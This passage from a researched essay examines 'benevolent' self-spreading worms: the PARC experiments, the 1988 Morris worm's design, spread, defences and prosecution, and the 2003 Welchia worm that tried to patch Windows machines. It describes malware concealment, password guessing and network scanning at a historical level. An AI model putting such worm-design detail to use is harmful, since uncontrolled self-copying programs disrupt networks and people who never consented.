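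The paper supports the conclusion that the PARC researchers failed badly at first to control their worms, then succeeded after adding better checks and outside monitoring. If Bontchev were right, the case would support a broader conclusion, that even cooperative researchers could not control a self-copying program on their own network.

One worm could become two when a repeater failed and split the network, which also counts against Weaver and Ellis's description of the worms as moving without duplicating.

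Press reports introduced other errors. The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* reported the overnight failure fairly accurately but wrongly said that the worm destroyed whatever programs its host machines were running. It displaced only the memory test on idle machines. The article was more reassuring about the risk of escape, noting that the worm worked only on the Ethernet and on one kind of computer.

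After the Morris worm disrupted the Internet in 1988, reporters revisited the PARC experiments. Markoff (1988), in *The Computer Jam*, listed a "vampire" worm alongside PARC's message-carrying and diagnostic worms, although Shoch and Hupp had reported the word as a colleague's nickname for programs that ran at night. Shoch told Markoff that worms were a very powerful problem-solving tool that somebody had now misused.

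## Spreading without meaning damage: the Morris worm of 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, wrote the worm that prompted Shoch's remark. He released it on the evening of 2 November 1988 onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. By the next morning it had overloaded machines at many of the main US research centres.

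The worm did its harm by running too many copies of itself on the same machine. It had no code for deleting or altering files. Morris had foreseen the problem of extra copies and included a check against them, but he deliberately weakened it.

### What Morris was trying to do

The most favourable account of Morris's purpose comes from the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit wrote that he wanted to demonstrate how poor computer network security was by exploiting flaws he had found. He meant the worm to spread widely but use little computer time, so that it wouldn't interfere with normal work. The judges could draw on a full trial, but the outcome of the appeal didn't depend on his goal, so they had little reason to examine it closely.

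The code is mostly consistent with this account. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) compares three reconstructions of the worm and concludes that it was "benign in intent" if only one version existed. The worm wrote to a machine's disk only to transfer itself and sent out nothing but copies. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), by two members of the team that took the worm apart at MIT, adds that it left nothing behind to do damage later and did not try to gain administrator privileges.

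Morris would also have had some reason to demonstrate the flaws. One was a debugging option in Sendmail, a widely used mail program. According to Eichin and Rochlis, several people had reported it to the developers at Berkeley, but later releases still had the option switched on. The other was in the finger service, which gives out information about a computer's users. Spafford heard second-hand that Morris had told staff at Carnegie Mellon University about that flaw more than a year earlier. If so, he had already tried reporting it, without getting it fixed.

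The main evidence against a benign reading is the effort Morris put into concealment. The worm ran under the name of a standard Unix program, scrambled the text in its code and deleted its files after loading them into memory. About every three minutes it replaced itself with a fresh process, which made it harder to notice and catch. Morris released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. Spafford thought the worm's faulty routine for contacting a machine at Berkeley might have been a decoy.

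Some secrecy would make sense in a demonstration, because administrators who spotted the worm at once would have stopped it before it showed much. But hiding the worm's origin protected only Morris. Someone would also have had to announce the demonstration for it to convince anyone, and the court's summary of the facts mentions no plan to do that.

Password guessing is harder to judge. The worm tried account names and simple variations on them, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own spelling dictionary. Weak passwords were a security problem, and the worm used the ones it guessed only to reach more machines. But to do this it impersonated particular people, and exploiting the two software flaws would have been enough to show that security was weak.

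Cornell appointed a commission to investigate, but Morris declined an interview on his lawyer's advice. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. It rejected the argument that Morris had meant to raise awareness of security, noting that society doesn't excuse burglary because it makes people think about safety, and suggested that he might have had no explicit purpose. According to a fuller copy of Meredith's article in comer's newsgroup post *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989), the commission found that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely and probably did not mean it to destroy data. It found no evidence that he wanted the worm to multiply uncontrollably.

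The commission and the court disagree about why Morris released the worm, but they largely agree that he intended it to spread unnoticed and without disrupting anyone's work. The commission's doubts about his motive deserve less weight because it had neither Morris's own account nor the trial evidence.

### The one-in-seven rule

Several copies on one machine would slow it down and give the worm away, so Morris had the copies check for one another. According to Spafford's analysis, each new copy went through these steps:

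1. It started running and tried to infect some other machines.
2. With a probability of one in seven, it skipped the check permanently. It then neither looked for other copies nor responded to them.
3. Otherwise, it tried to contact another copy on the same machine.
4. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers. Whether the sum was odd or even decided which of them would quit.
5. The losing copy kept running until it had tried the obvious passwords and at least ten words from its list.

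The court described the rule differently, saying that the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before entering, and entered anyway every seventh time it found one. Spafford and the MIT team worked from the code, so their version is more reliable. The difference matters because, in the actual program, even a copy that was about to quit had already broken in, used the machine's processor and attacked other machines.

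According to the court, Morris wanted an exception because he feared that administrators would program their computers to falsely answer yes, an easy way to kill the worm. With the one-in-seven rule, a false answer could stop only about six copies in seven. But the remaining copies also ignored true answers. At PARC, Shoch and Hupp had wanted their worms to be easy to stop, so their limit on copies didn't need such an exception.

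### How the copies piled up

Suppose that a new copy reaches a machine every five minutes and that a losing copy takes another half hour to quit. These figures are invented, and they assume that the check otherwise works perfectly. Of the 12 copies that arrive each hour, one in seven on average, or about 1.7, are permanent. The other 10.3 take part in the check. One of these survives, and at any time about five losing copies have yet to quit.

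| Hours since the first arrival | Copies that have arrived | Permanent copies | All copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 72 | 10 | 16 |
| 12 | 144 | 21 | 27 |
| 24 | 288 | 41 | 47 |

Without the one-in-seven rule, the total would level off at about seven.

Morris was counting on restarts to clear away the permanent copies. Shutting down a computer killed the worm, and the court noted that this typically happened every week or two. If one copy arrived per day, a machine restarted weekly would gather about one permanent copy between restarts, which would hardly matter. If one arrived every five minutes, it would gather 288. The rule was disastrous because Morris had underestimated how often copies would arrive.

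Real machines could collect more permanent copies than the example suggests, because a copy also became permanent when its check failed. Eichin and Rochlis found that if several copies started within a few seconds of one another, each might find no other copy to contact. Only one could then become the copy that listened for newcomers, and the rest never checked again. A heavily loaded machine could also respond too slowly for the exchange of numbers to succeed, so overload produced more permanent copies, which added to the load.

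More copies on one machine also meant that more copies reached others. Each copy attacked its targets in random order, and a new copy did not inherit a list of machines already infected. Tomlinson had considered giving copies such a list in the 1970s. At the MIT Statistics Center, staff tried for some time to remove the worm from their workstations, but the machines kept reinfecting one another. Elsewhere, some machines failed completely when they ran out of room for new processes.

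Spafford concluded that Morris had not understood how the worm would spread, since somebody who didn't care was unlikely to have included a check. But Morris may have had some warning. In a message that McJones quotes, a former employee of the computer company DEC recalls accidentally bringing down its internal network of about 100 machines with a worm in 1980. He says a project leader told Morris about it during a summer internship. This recollection is second-hand and dates from decades later, but if it is right, Morris knew that a worm could get out of control even when nobody meant any harm.

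Morris also seems to have tested how the worm broke into machines more carefully than what it did once inside. Cornell's mail logs show somebody testing the Sendmail attack from 19 October, two weeks before the release, but Spafford saw little sign that anyone had tested the whole program.

### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 computers comes from a television interview at MIT on Thursday evening, the day after the release. MIT staff said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis admit that the 10% was "a pure guess". Reporters applied the 10% figure to the whole Internet, and some wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

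MIT was not necessarily typical. The worm could run only on two makes of computer, Sun 3s and VAXes, and Ohio State University escaped because its known machines were of other types. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a report for the US General Accounting Office, cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network and estimated that there were 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines. But someone at Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's 2,500 or so Unix machines. If that was even roughly right, the lower end of the Harvard range is too low. The Cornell commission said only that the number was surely in the thousands, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

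Estimates of the cost vary even more. The same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million, while a computer security trade association claimed about $96 million, which the commission called "grossly exaggerated". The court estimated from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Hoy and colleagues report higher figures for two government laboratories, $72,500 at NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 at Lawrence Livermore, mostly for staff time. They found no lasting damage to files or data.

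### A warning that arrived two days late

When Morris realised how fast the worm was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, someone there sent an anonymous message to an Internet mailing list, warning that a virus might be loose and listing three precautions: fix or switch off the finger service, disable Sendmail's debugging option and switch off a service for running commands remotely. Andy Sudduth of Harvard later acknowledged writing it. He had left his name off because he didn't want to explain how he knew.

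The message was valuable because nobody fighting the worm had yet identified the finger flaw, and a detailed public description did not appear until 7:21 that evening, almost 16 hours later. But the message got stuck at a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis. Many sites had also shut down their mail systems because the worm was spreading through them, which cut off advice on how to stop it.

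The time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce show that Sudduth's message reached their system at MIT at 5:59 on Saturday morning, more than 50 hours after he sent it. By then most sites had removed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis put the delays at only 20 hours and then another six.

Even prompt delivery of the anonymous message might not have been enough, because administrators were receiving conflicting advice and had little reason to trust it over the rest. A telephone call to Berkeley, where programmers were working on the problem that night, would probably have done more good. The Cornell commission criticised Morris for making only minimal efforts to stop the worm and for not telling anyone in a position of responsibility. Morris also had no equivalent of the PARC stop command, so once the worm was loose he could only ask other people to defend their machines.

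### How others stopped it

Programmers at several universities worked out the defences without Morris's help. At 5:58 on Thursday morning, Keith Bostic at Berkeley posted a fix for Sendmail. He also suggested renaming the compiler and the loader, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. The worm needed both to install itself, so renaming them blocked it however it got in, even by routes nobody had discovered yet.

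That evening a group at Purdue found a simpler method, which was to create a directory with the name the worm needed for its program file. The worm could not replace the directory, so the installation failed, though the attempt still used some processor time. By the end of the day, Berkeley had also posted a repair for the finger service. According to Hoy and colleagues, most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening.

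Disconnecting from the network also protected machines, but it cut their administrators off from the fixes. The managers of the military network closed its links to the research network for almost a day. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, which let them exchange findings and reconstructed code.

### Why the law did not ask about damage

Prosecutors could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, though nobody had applied it to such a case. The act made it a crime to access certain computers intentionally and without authorization if this caused enough loss. Markoff (1989), in *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network*, reported in July 1989 that Morris faced a single felony count under the act. A jury convicted him the following year. According to an FBI account on MuckRock, he was the first person convicted under the 1986 law.

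Morris appealed. The relevant provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorized use, causing losses that total at least $1,000 across all affected sites within a year. (A federal interest computer was, roughly, one that the US government used or had a stake in.) Morris accepted that he had meant to get into the computers but argued that "intentionally" also applied to the harm, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people using them.

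Morris had some support for his reading. A Senate report described the provision as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and a House report called the offence "malicious damage". The government pointed to a comma in the provision that separated the access from the harm, but the judges did not think it settled the matter.

The judges gave more weight to the law's history. The 1984 version had used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the harm. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only for the access. The Senate had wanted the stricter word to protect people who got into someone else's files by accident, a concern about access rather than what happens afterwards. The judges acknowledged that some passages in the reports supported Morris's reading, but concluded that the government did not have to prove any intent to cause harm. Their reading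 seems better, though Morris's was not unreasonable.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorization, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was entitled to send mail to other machines. The judges replied that he had used flaws in the mail program and the finger service to enter computers where he had no account, rather than using the programs to send mail or look anyone up. The worm had also guessed passwords to get into such computers.

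Morris lost his appeal. He avoided prison but had to serve three years of probation, do 400 hours of community service, and pay a $10,050 fine plus the cost of his supervision.

Even if Morris wanted only to expose weak security, as the court said, that was no defence. The same reasoning would apply to someone who released a worm to repair other people's computers. That person would be entering the machines deliberately, and if the worm caused enough loss, it wouldn't matter under the court's reading of the law that the loss was accidental. A good purpose might still influence a prosecutor's decision or a judge's sentence.

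Congress later rewrote the provision, but the change did not make this defence work. Course slides from the University of Illinois quote two offences from the newer text, both of which require intentional access to a protected computer without authorization. One also requires the person to cause damage recklessly, while the other requires only that the access cause damage and loss. A very careful author could therefore contest the first charge but could still face the second. The newer text also defines damage to include any impairment to the availability of a system, so a worm that only made computers too slow to use could still count as causing damage.

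## Repairing computers by infecting them: Welchia

Welchia, also called Nachi, was a worm that appeared in August 2003 and was meant to repair the Windows computers it infected. It was better designed than the Morris worm because it ran only one copy per machine and gave each copy an expiry date. Both features largely worked, but Weaver and Ellis judged Welchia far more disruptive to networks than Blaster, the worm it removed.

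### Blaster

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft announced the flaw that both worms used and published a patch for it. Blaster appeared 26 days later, on 11 August, according to *Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004), a technical study of Welchia.

Blaster searched for new hosts by trying 20 consecutive network addresses at a time. Its attack could crash the Windows service that handles remote procedure calls, which made the computer restart without warning. Blaster's author also programmed infected machines to flood Microsoft's update site with requests on certain dates, which could have made it harder for people to get the patch.

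Welchia followed on 18 August, 33 days after the patch became available. Some owners who hadn't installed the patch had probably never heard of it, while others, like the US Navy, were still testing it, and Welchia could not distinguish between the two groups.

### What Welchia did on each machine

Three Symantec researchers, Peter Ferrie, Frédéric Perriot and Péter Ször, took the worm apart for the October 2003 issue of Virus Bulletin. Their analysis and Griffith's agree on most of the sequence:

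1. After breaking into a machine, the attacking copy looked for a file with the worm's name. If it found one, it left without copying itself.
2. Otherwise it transferred the worm's file and started it. The new copy checked whether another copy was already running, and quit if so.
3. The new copy installed itself as a Windows service, so that it would start again whenever the computer did.
4. It ended any running program called "msblast" and deleted Blaster's file.
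5. It checked the computer's clock and removed itself if the year was 2004.
6. If Microsoft's patch was missing, it tried to download and install it, then restarted the computer.
7. It tested the Internet connection by looking up Microsoft's address. If that failed, it waited ten minutes and tried again. If it succeeded, the worm began searching for other machines.

Griffith lists steps 5 and 6 in this order in one place and in the reverse order in another. The difference matters only for machines that still lacked the patch in 2004. In the reverse order, the worm would have tried one last time to install the patch before removing itself.

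Welchia's two checks for existing copies had no random exception like Morris's one-in-seven rule, so copies did not pile up on a machine. Unlike Blaster, Welchia normally left the Windows service it attacked running, according to Virus Bulletin, so an infected computer didn't keep restarting. The standard Windows command for stopping a service also worked on the worm.

But an owner was less likely to notice a worm that caused so little trouble on the machine itself. Its two files had the names of ordinary Windows files, and it copied the descriptions of its services from legitimate services.

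Each search cycle covered 393,216 addresses in four phases. The worm first searched the 65,536 addresses in the block that contained its own machine, then three nearby blocks of the same size. Next it searched one of 76 blocks from a built-in list, most of which belonged to Chinese organisations. Finally it tried 65,536 addresses picked at random from certain ranges. The worm then deleted Blaster again, in case it had returned, and started over.

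Welchia kept searching for other computers whether or not its repair had worked. A computer that it had cleaned and patched on its first day could go on scanning until the worm expired in January, long after the worm had done anything useful for the computer's owner.

### Where the repair fell short

Welchia removed only the original version of Blaster. Griffith notes that two other versions were already circulating when Welchia appeared.

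Sources disagree on which language versions of Windows Welchia could patch. Virus Bulletin and Griffith's main text list US English, Korean, Japanese, and simplified and traditional Chinese. F-Secure found links to only eight patch files, which covered all of these except Japanese, on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Griffith also printed the text he extracted from the worm's file, and it contains the same eight links. Perhaps the worm recognised Japanese systems but had no patch for them. None of the lists includes German, French or Spanish. On a German computer, Welchia could remove Blaster and install itself, but it left the flaw open.

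Even with a supported language, the download could fail. Many companies block direct connections to the web and make their computers go through a proxy, an intermediary server. Griffith found that Welchia ignored the computer's proxy settings, so it could not fetch the patch on such a network. Each new machine received the worm from another infected machine rather than from the web, so Welchia could still spread there and, in principle, infect a whole company without patching any of its computers.

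Even when the download succeeded, Welchia did not always install the patch soundly. Microsoft warned that the worm installed it "improperly", which could leave the computer vulnerable and cause problems when somebody later tried to install the patch correctly. The worm also used an installation mode that saves no copies of the replaced files, so the patch did not appear in the list of programs that the owner could remove. Griffith points out that the patch might break other software, as the Navy had feared. If it did, the owner had no easy way to remove it.

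Microsoft later replaced this patch with one that also fixed a second flaw in the same part of Windows. Welchia's links to the old patch were hard-coded, so it could not switch to the new one. An administrator who distributed patches centrally could have sent out the replacement.

The worm may also have missed many of the machines that Blaster had infected. Blaster attacked both Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Griffith and Microsoft say that Welchia did too, but Virus Bulletin found that its attack through the flaw that Blaster also used was specific to Windows XP, and F-Secure agrees. If Virus Bulletin and F-Secure are right, Welchia could not have spread to an ordinary Windows 2000 desktop PC that had Blaster.

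Welchia also spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had published a patch for that flaw in March, but Welchia didn't install it. Virus Bulletin found that the attack worked only on certain Asian-language systems. On a typical US English system, it crashed the web server.

The second flaw let Welchia infect machines that didn't need its repair. Vincent Weafer of Symantec told Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, that an owner who had already installed the patch against Blaster was still at risk. The table shows how the result varied by machine.

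| Machine infected by Welchia | Blaster | Flaw that Blaster used |
|---|---|---|
| English-language PC with the original Blaster and direct web access | Gone | Closed if the installation worked |
| Same PC behind a company proxy | Gone | Still open |
| German-language PC with the original Blaster | Gone | Still open |
| English-language PC with a later version of Blaster | Still there | Closed if the installation worked |
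| Chinese-language web server whose owner had installed the patch | Never there | Already closed |

### Why the pings overwhelmed networks

Many network addresses have no computer behind them, and trying to connect to those addresses wastes time. Welchia therefore pinged each address first and attacked only if something answered. Each ping was 92 bytes long, so a sweep of 65,536 addresses sent about 6 MB. That is not much for one computer, but a thousand infected machines would together send about 6 GB if each made one sweep, and about 36 GB if each completed a full cycle, not counting the replies.

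Most of this traffic served no purpose, because the copies could not share what they had found. If the thousand machines belonged to one organisation with a single block of addresses, all of them would begin by pinging that block. Every address would receive a thousand pings, although one sweep of 6 MB would have found every machine that was switched on. Limiting each machine to one copy did not prevent this duplication, which was between machines.

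The rate of the pings mattered as well as their total size. If each infected machine sent 300 pings per second, an invented figure, it would finish a sweep in less than four minutes. A thousand such machines would together send 300,000 pings, or about 220 megabits, per second, which is more than twice what a 100-megabit office link can carry.

Blaster also scanned continuously, but Weaver and Ellis explain that it did so at a low rate and with ordinary connection requests. Computers slow down ordinary network traffic when messages start to go missing. Welchia's pings did not slow down in this way, so the worm kept sending them into an already congested network.

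Routers, the devices that pass traffic between networks, also had to handle every ping separately, however small it was. Cisco, which made many of them, warned customers that the pings could overload a device's processor and make it drop other traffic. Pings to unused addresses caused extra work. A router that receives a message for a local address sends out a request to find the machine with that address, and if no machine has it, the router gets no reply. *ICMP on Abilene* (Pearson, 2003) reported that large numbers of these requests had made some routers unstable.

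Pearson ran a service that shared security warnings among US universities, and Abilene was a high-speed network that connected many of them. On 27 August, nine days after Welchia appeared, pings and related messages entering Abilene regularly peaked at about 450,000 per second. If each was 92 bytes long, that is about 330 megabits per second. A week earlier, Pearson had cautioned that nothing tied the increase directly to Welchia, though the worm must have caused some of it. The timing and the unusual size of the pings make Welchia the likely cause of most of the rise. One of the Virus Bulletin researchers counted Welchia's pings at a single home connection until 3 September and saw no sign of a decline.

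Nearly all the engineers dealing with the problem blamed the pings. Time instead blamed too many computers on the same network downloading the patch at once. Those downloads may have added to the load, but each machine needed only one successful download, while the pings went on for months.

The pings were easy to recognise because they were all 92 bytes long and contained the same filler. Some universities first blocked every ping, but Pearson passed on reports that this interfered with Microsoft's directory service, which many networks use to manage accounts and logins. Blocking only 92-byte pings avoided the problem and also slowed the worm's spread, because Welchia didn't attack a machine that failed to answer.

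### The Navy's network

Antivirus software had kept Blaster out of the Navy Marine Corps Intranet but had not fixed the flaw Blaster exploited, so a different worm could still use that flaw. Welchia arrived at 3:05 p.m. on Monday 18 August, the day it was discovered, a Navy spokeswoman told IT World Canada. Late that evening, Symantec released an update that could recognise Welchia, and EDS, the contractor that ran the network, began installing it within minutes. By then the worm was on thousands of PCs. The Navy had contained it by Wednesday morning, according to Route Fifty.

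Accounts of the damage vary. EDS described intermittent delays in sending external email and reaching some shared drives, and said individual PCs still worked. Nicholas Weaver, who later co-wrote the article against white worms, cited a press report on 21 August that three-quarters of the network was unusable.

Route Fifty's figure of 50,000 badly slowed PCs would be about half the network, which had 96,815 users at the time. EDS had a reason to play the trouble down, since it had a contract worth billions of dollars and had recently called the network the most secure in government. But the Navy also denied early reports that the network had gone offline, and the worm never reached the classified part. Route Fifty's account of a severe slowdown seems the most reliable, partly because a Navy captain described the episode to it as an inadvertent denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic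 that keeps people from using a system.

The Navy had no Blaster infection for Welchia to remove. At best, the worm could have patched these PCs a few days before the Navy did.

### Universities, an airline and the State Department

By 19 August several universities had reported serious slowdowns to Pearson. Theresa Rowe of Oakland University in Michigan wrote that the pings had "effectively stopped all traffic", although the university was also recovering from a power cut. Elinor Mills Abreu reported that Welchia had crippled or congested networks around the world, including Air Canada's check-in system. She didn't say how long the trouble lasted or how many passengers it affected.

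Weafer told Naraine that the congestion from Welchia had cut some companies off from important servers and was preventing administrators from removing Blaster. Once administrators had found the machines with Welchia, they had to go from desk to desk to disinfect them.

On 23 September, five weeks after its release, the worm got into the US State Department's unclassified network. The department shut down its computers at noon and had restored service to its embassies by 9 p.m. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* reported that officials had closed the connection between Washington and the embassies to protect the worldwide system. During those nine hours, consular staff abroad could not check visa applicants against the department's database of suspected terrorists and criminals.

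The first reports suggested that the worm had infected the database itself. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* quoted an internal message to embassies saying that the database was down "due to a virus found in the system". A spokeswoman then said in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* that the worm had never reached the database and that the interruption was purely a precaution.

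The denial is plausible. "The system" could easily have meant the department's network, and somebody writing to embassies during an outage might not have known the details. A deliberate shutdown also explains why name checks could resume that evening, while the department was still restoring some of its PCs in Washington the next day. The worm still caused harm by prompting the shutdown, because officials had no safe way of knowing what an unknown program on their network might do, even if its author said it was there to help.

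The consequences for travellers seem to have been small. Officials could still issue a visa if they had already completed the name check, and a spokeswoman for the embassy in Seoul called the outage short and "not a major problem".

### Bank machines

Diebold, the manufacturer, confirmed to Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, that Welchia had infected cash machines at two financial institutions in August. The machines ran a version of Windows XP with the same flaw as office PCs. Once infected, they began scanning for other computers, which set off the banks' intrusion alarms, and the banks' systems automatically disconnected the machines. Diebold would not name the institutions, and Abreu reported that the number of infected machines was unknown.

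According to ATM Marketplace, the shutdown was the only harm, and Diebold had already adapted Microsoft's patch for its machines and offered it to customers. The two institutions were careless not to install it, but the incident also illustrates a problem with Welchia's approach. Diebold had found it necessary to adapt the patch for cash machines, while Welchia had links only to Microsoft's standard versions for ordinary computers.

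### Whether the expiry date worked

Virus Bulletin pointed out that a copy of Welchia checked the date only when it started, so a computer that nobody restarted would keep scanning into the new year. This made little difference for a PC that its owner switched off every night, but a server might run for months without a restart.

Griffith adds that the year had to be exactly 2004. A computer that stayed off throughout 2004 would therefore resume scanning when somebody turned it on in 2005. The same would happen on a machine whose clock was wrong. A test for any year after 2003 would have caught most of these cases.

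A later version, Welchia.C, was due to remove itself on 1 June 2004 or after running for 120 days. Some accounts wrongly say that the original Welchia would also expire after 120 days, if that came before its set removal date. Under that rule, its first copies would have begun to disappear on 16 December 2003, but reports from network operators fit January better.

Michael Lewinski, a network operator, wrote on 16 January 2004 that Welchia was "basically dead". Before the expiry date, it had made up about half of all incoming flows on his network, and pings had since fallen back to their earlier level. A flow is a record of messages passing between two addresses, and a single ping can count as one, so half of the flows could have been much less than half of the data.

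Four days later, Van Dussen (2004) gave other operators a similar report in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*. He had tracked the worm since August and estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines. After 1 January, the remaining machines had apparently restarted, the worm had removed itself and traffic had returned to normal.

If Van Dussen was right, the expiry date removed Welchia from more than twice as many machines as owners and administrators had cleaned in four and a half months. He did not explain how he made the estimate, and neither report shows that every copy was gone. Some operators were still blocking the pings, but they had started in August, so the filters don't explain a sudden fall in January.

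The expiry date worked, but it came too late to prevent the harm. The Navy, the universities and Air Canada had their trouble in the first days, more than four months before that date. Owners could make the worm remove itself sooner by setting a computer's clock to 2004 and restarting, a method that Griffith and F-Secure both describe. However, somebody had to do this on each machine, so it was little better than any other way of disinfecting it.

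The expiry also had a drawback for machines that Welchia had failed to patch. While Welchia was running, it deleted the original Blaster at the end of each search cycle, but after it expired, Blaster could return and remain on those machines.

### What Welchia repaired

Nobody seems to have published a count of the machines that Welchia cleaned or patched. The number it infected is also uncertain. Nextgov wrote that Welchia had infected hundreds of thousands of computers, but CBS News gave the same figure for Welchia and Blaster together. Van Dussen wrote that "thousands, (millions?)" of machines were still infected at the end of 2003.

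It is also unclear how many computers Blaster infected. Estimates range from about 100,000 in its first week to the 8 million that Microsoft reported cleaning in January 2004. Blaster's activity began to fall within hours of its peak, as people patched machines or blocked its traffic, so many of the computers that were easiest to fix had been dealt with before Welchia arrived.

A count of patched machines would still overstate the benefit, because some owners would soon have installed the patch themselves. Welchia helped most on machines that nobody else was going to patch. Van Dussen's estimate suggests that there were many of these, since most owners apparently never dealt with Welchia either. A home computer in the United States or South Korea, connected directly to the internet and owned by someone who ignored security warnings, might have got a working patch from Welchia and kept it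 after the worm expired. There may have been a great many such computers, but news reports would not have mentioned them as they did the Navy's trouble, so the published record probably makes the balance of benefit and harm look somewhat worse than it was.

The harm is also hard to add up, but much of it is on record. Welchia flooded networks, which harmed everyone who used them, including people who had patched their machines in July and had nothing to gain from the worm. Even a large number of successful repairs would not have compensated them.

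Welchia also failed to get rid of Blaster. More than two years later, eWeek reported that Microsoft's free removal tool was still deleting between 500 and 800 copies of Blaster a day. Microsoft's Matthew Braverman thought the worm survived on computers that nobody would ever update or disinfect. These computers most needed a repair that didn't depend on their owners, but Welchia had either missed them, failed to patch them, or expired before Blaster reached them.

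## Cure or takeover: other programs that removed infections

Welchia deleted Blaster and then tried to close the flaw that both worms used. These repairs alone are weak evidence of a good motive, because somebody who wanted to control the computer would also delete Blaster and close the flaw to keep rivals out.

Some viruses removed other viruses long before Welchia. Den Zuko, which spread on PC disks, removed an older virus called Brain. Szor (2005), in *Strategies of Computer Worms*, notes that people often call such programs "beneficial" viruses. But Bontchev points out that Den Zuko replaced Brain with itself, so the disk's owner still had a virus. He regards such removal as a way for a virus to survive among competitors, and he groups Den Zuko with Neuroquila, which disabled antivirus programs.

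The worms Sasser and Gaobot later competed for the same Windows computers, and Gaobot's author produced a version that altered Sasser instead of deleting it. According to Szor, the altered Sasser kept breaking into other machines but delivered Gaobot to them. Deleting Sasser would have made Gaobot look more like a cure, but its author's motive would have been the same.

### Was Welchia a rival?

Weaver and Ellis make the fullest case that Welchia was a competitor. They had heard of attackers who patched even holes unrelated to the one they had broken in through. But someone might clean and patch a machine either to help its owner or to keep rivals out, so their case depends heavily on their claim that Welchia opened a backdoor.

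Others had reached a similar view within days of the worm's appearance. Kaspersky Lab's *Welchia* (2003), published on 19 August, placed the worm among viruses that attack other malicious programs while "fighting for control of the system". A US National Institutes of Health notice, archived by the University of North Texas, warned that Welchia was designed so that it could keep control of the machines it infected, and that it listened on a network port for commands.

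The technical evidence suggests that the worm had no backdoor. This is the most important question in the case, because someone who only wanted to repair computers would have no need to get back into them. Irwin (2003), in *W32/Welchia, W32/Nachi backdoor?*, asked a security mailing list about the port after reading two warnings of a backdoor. When someone connected to the port, the worm seemed to disconnect after a few characters. Michael Mueller replied the same day that he "wouldn't call it a backdoor".

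Mueller explained that Welchia used the port to spread. When the worm broke into a new machine, that machine connected back to the port on the attacking machine, where the worm answered with a fixed series of commands that made the new machine fetch its files. The worm did not use the port to receive commands from its author, and Mueller thought that an outsider could take over a machine through it only by finding a bug in the worm itself.

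The Virus Bulletin analysis describes the same exchange. Its summary of what Welchia did to a host lists removing Blaster and patching some systems but doesn't mention a backdoor. Weaver and Ellis don't say which feature they meant, and they probably relied on the early warnings.

Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003) reported Symantec's objection that Welchia weakened security by installing a file-transfer server on every infected machine. Welchia did install the server, and an outsider might have been able to misuse it because its protocol required no password. But Welchia needed the server to pass its files to new machines, so this looks more like carelessness than a plan to regain access later.

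Welchia's expiry date is the best evidence that its purpose was benign, since somebody collecting hijacked computers would hardly give them all up after four and a half months. The worm also stopped when an owner told Windows to stop it. But an expiry date doesn't prove much by itself, because a malicious author may want an old version to disappear before releasing the next. The same issue of Virus Bulletin describes Sobig, a family of email worms from 2003 that could download and run any program their author chose. Five versions had expiry dates between 31 May and 10 September. Unlike Sobig, Welchia had no known way for its author to use the infected machines before it expired.

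The Virus Bulletin analysts preferred to call Welchia a "jealous worm". They pointed out that its patch hindered both worms but hurt Blaster more, because Welchia could still get in through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server software. They were right about the effect, but it is weak evidence of the motive, because somebody who wanted exclusive use of a web server would have closed the second flaw too, and Welchia left it open to everyone.

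Welchia's author probably wanted to remove Blaster and had no plan to use the machines. Weaver and Ellis seem to be wrong about the backdoor, but they are right that cleaning and patching are not enough to show good intent. An owner who found Welchia in August 2003 would have had to weigh official warnings of a backdoor against a mailing-list reply.

A second version, Welchia.B, appeared in February 2004, but nobody has shown that it had the same author as the first. It removed another worm, MyDoom, and replaced a system file that MyDoom had altered, according to eWeek's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message*. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) reported its arrival on 12 February, the day the original MyDoom was due to stop spreading.

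Sources disagree about which flaw Welchia.B patched. Route Fifty's *New worm attempts to remove MyDoom* (2004) and The Register wrote that it tried to close a flaw it had used to get in, while eWeek named a flaw in a different part of Windows. F-Secure's *Welchi.B* found that the worm deleted itself if the computer's date fell in June. Its author had something besides repair in mind, since The Register reported that the worm might display the text "LET HISTORY TELL FUTURE !" with references to the atomic bombs of the Second World War.

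### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a cure from a takeover:

1. Does the program leave when it has finished the repair? A program that stays goes on using the machine, whatever it has fixed.
2. Does its author keep access? A stop command is a limited form of access, because it can only end the program. A general backdoor lets the author do anything.
3. Does it tell the owner? An owner who knows about the repair can check it, undo it or do it properly.
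4. Does it repair more than its own way in? Closing only the hole it used is what a rival would do.

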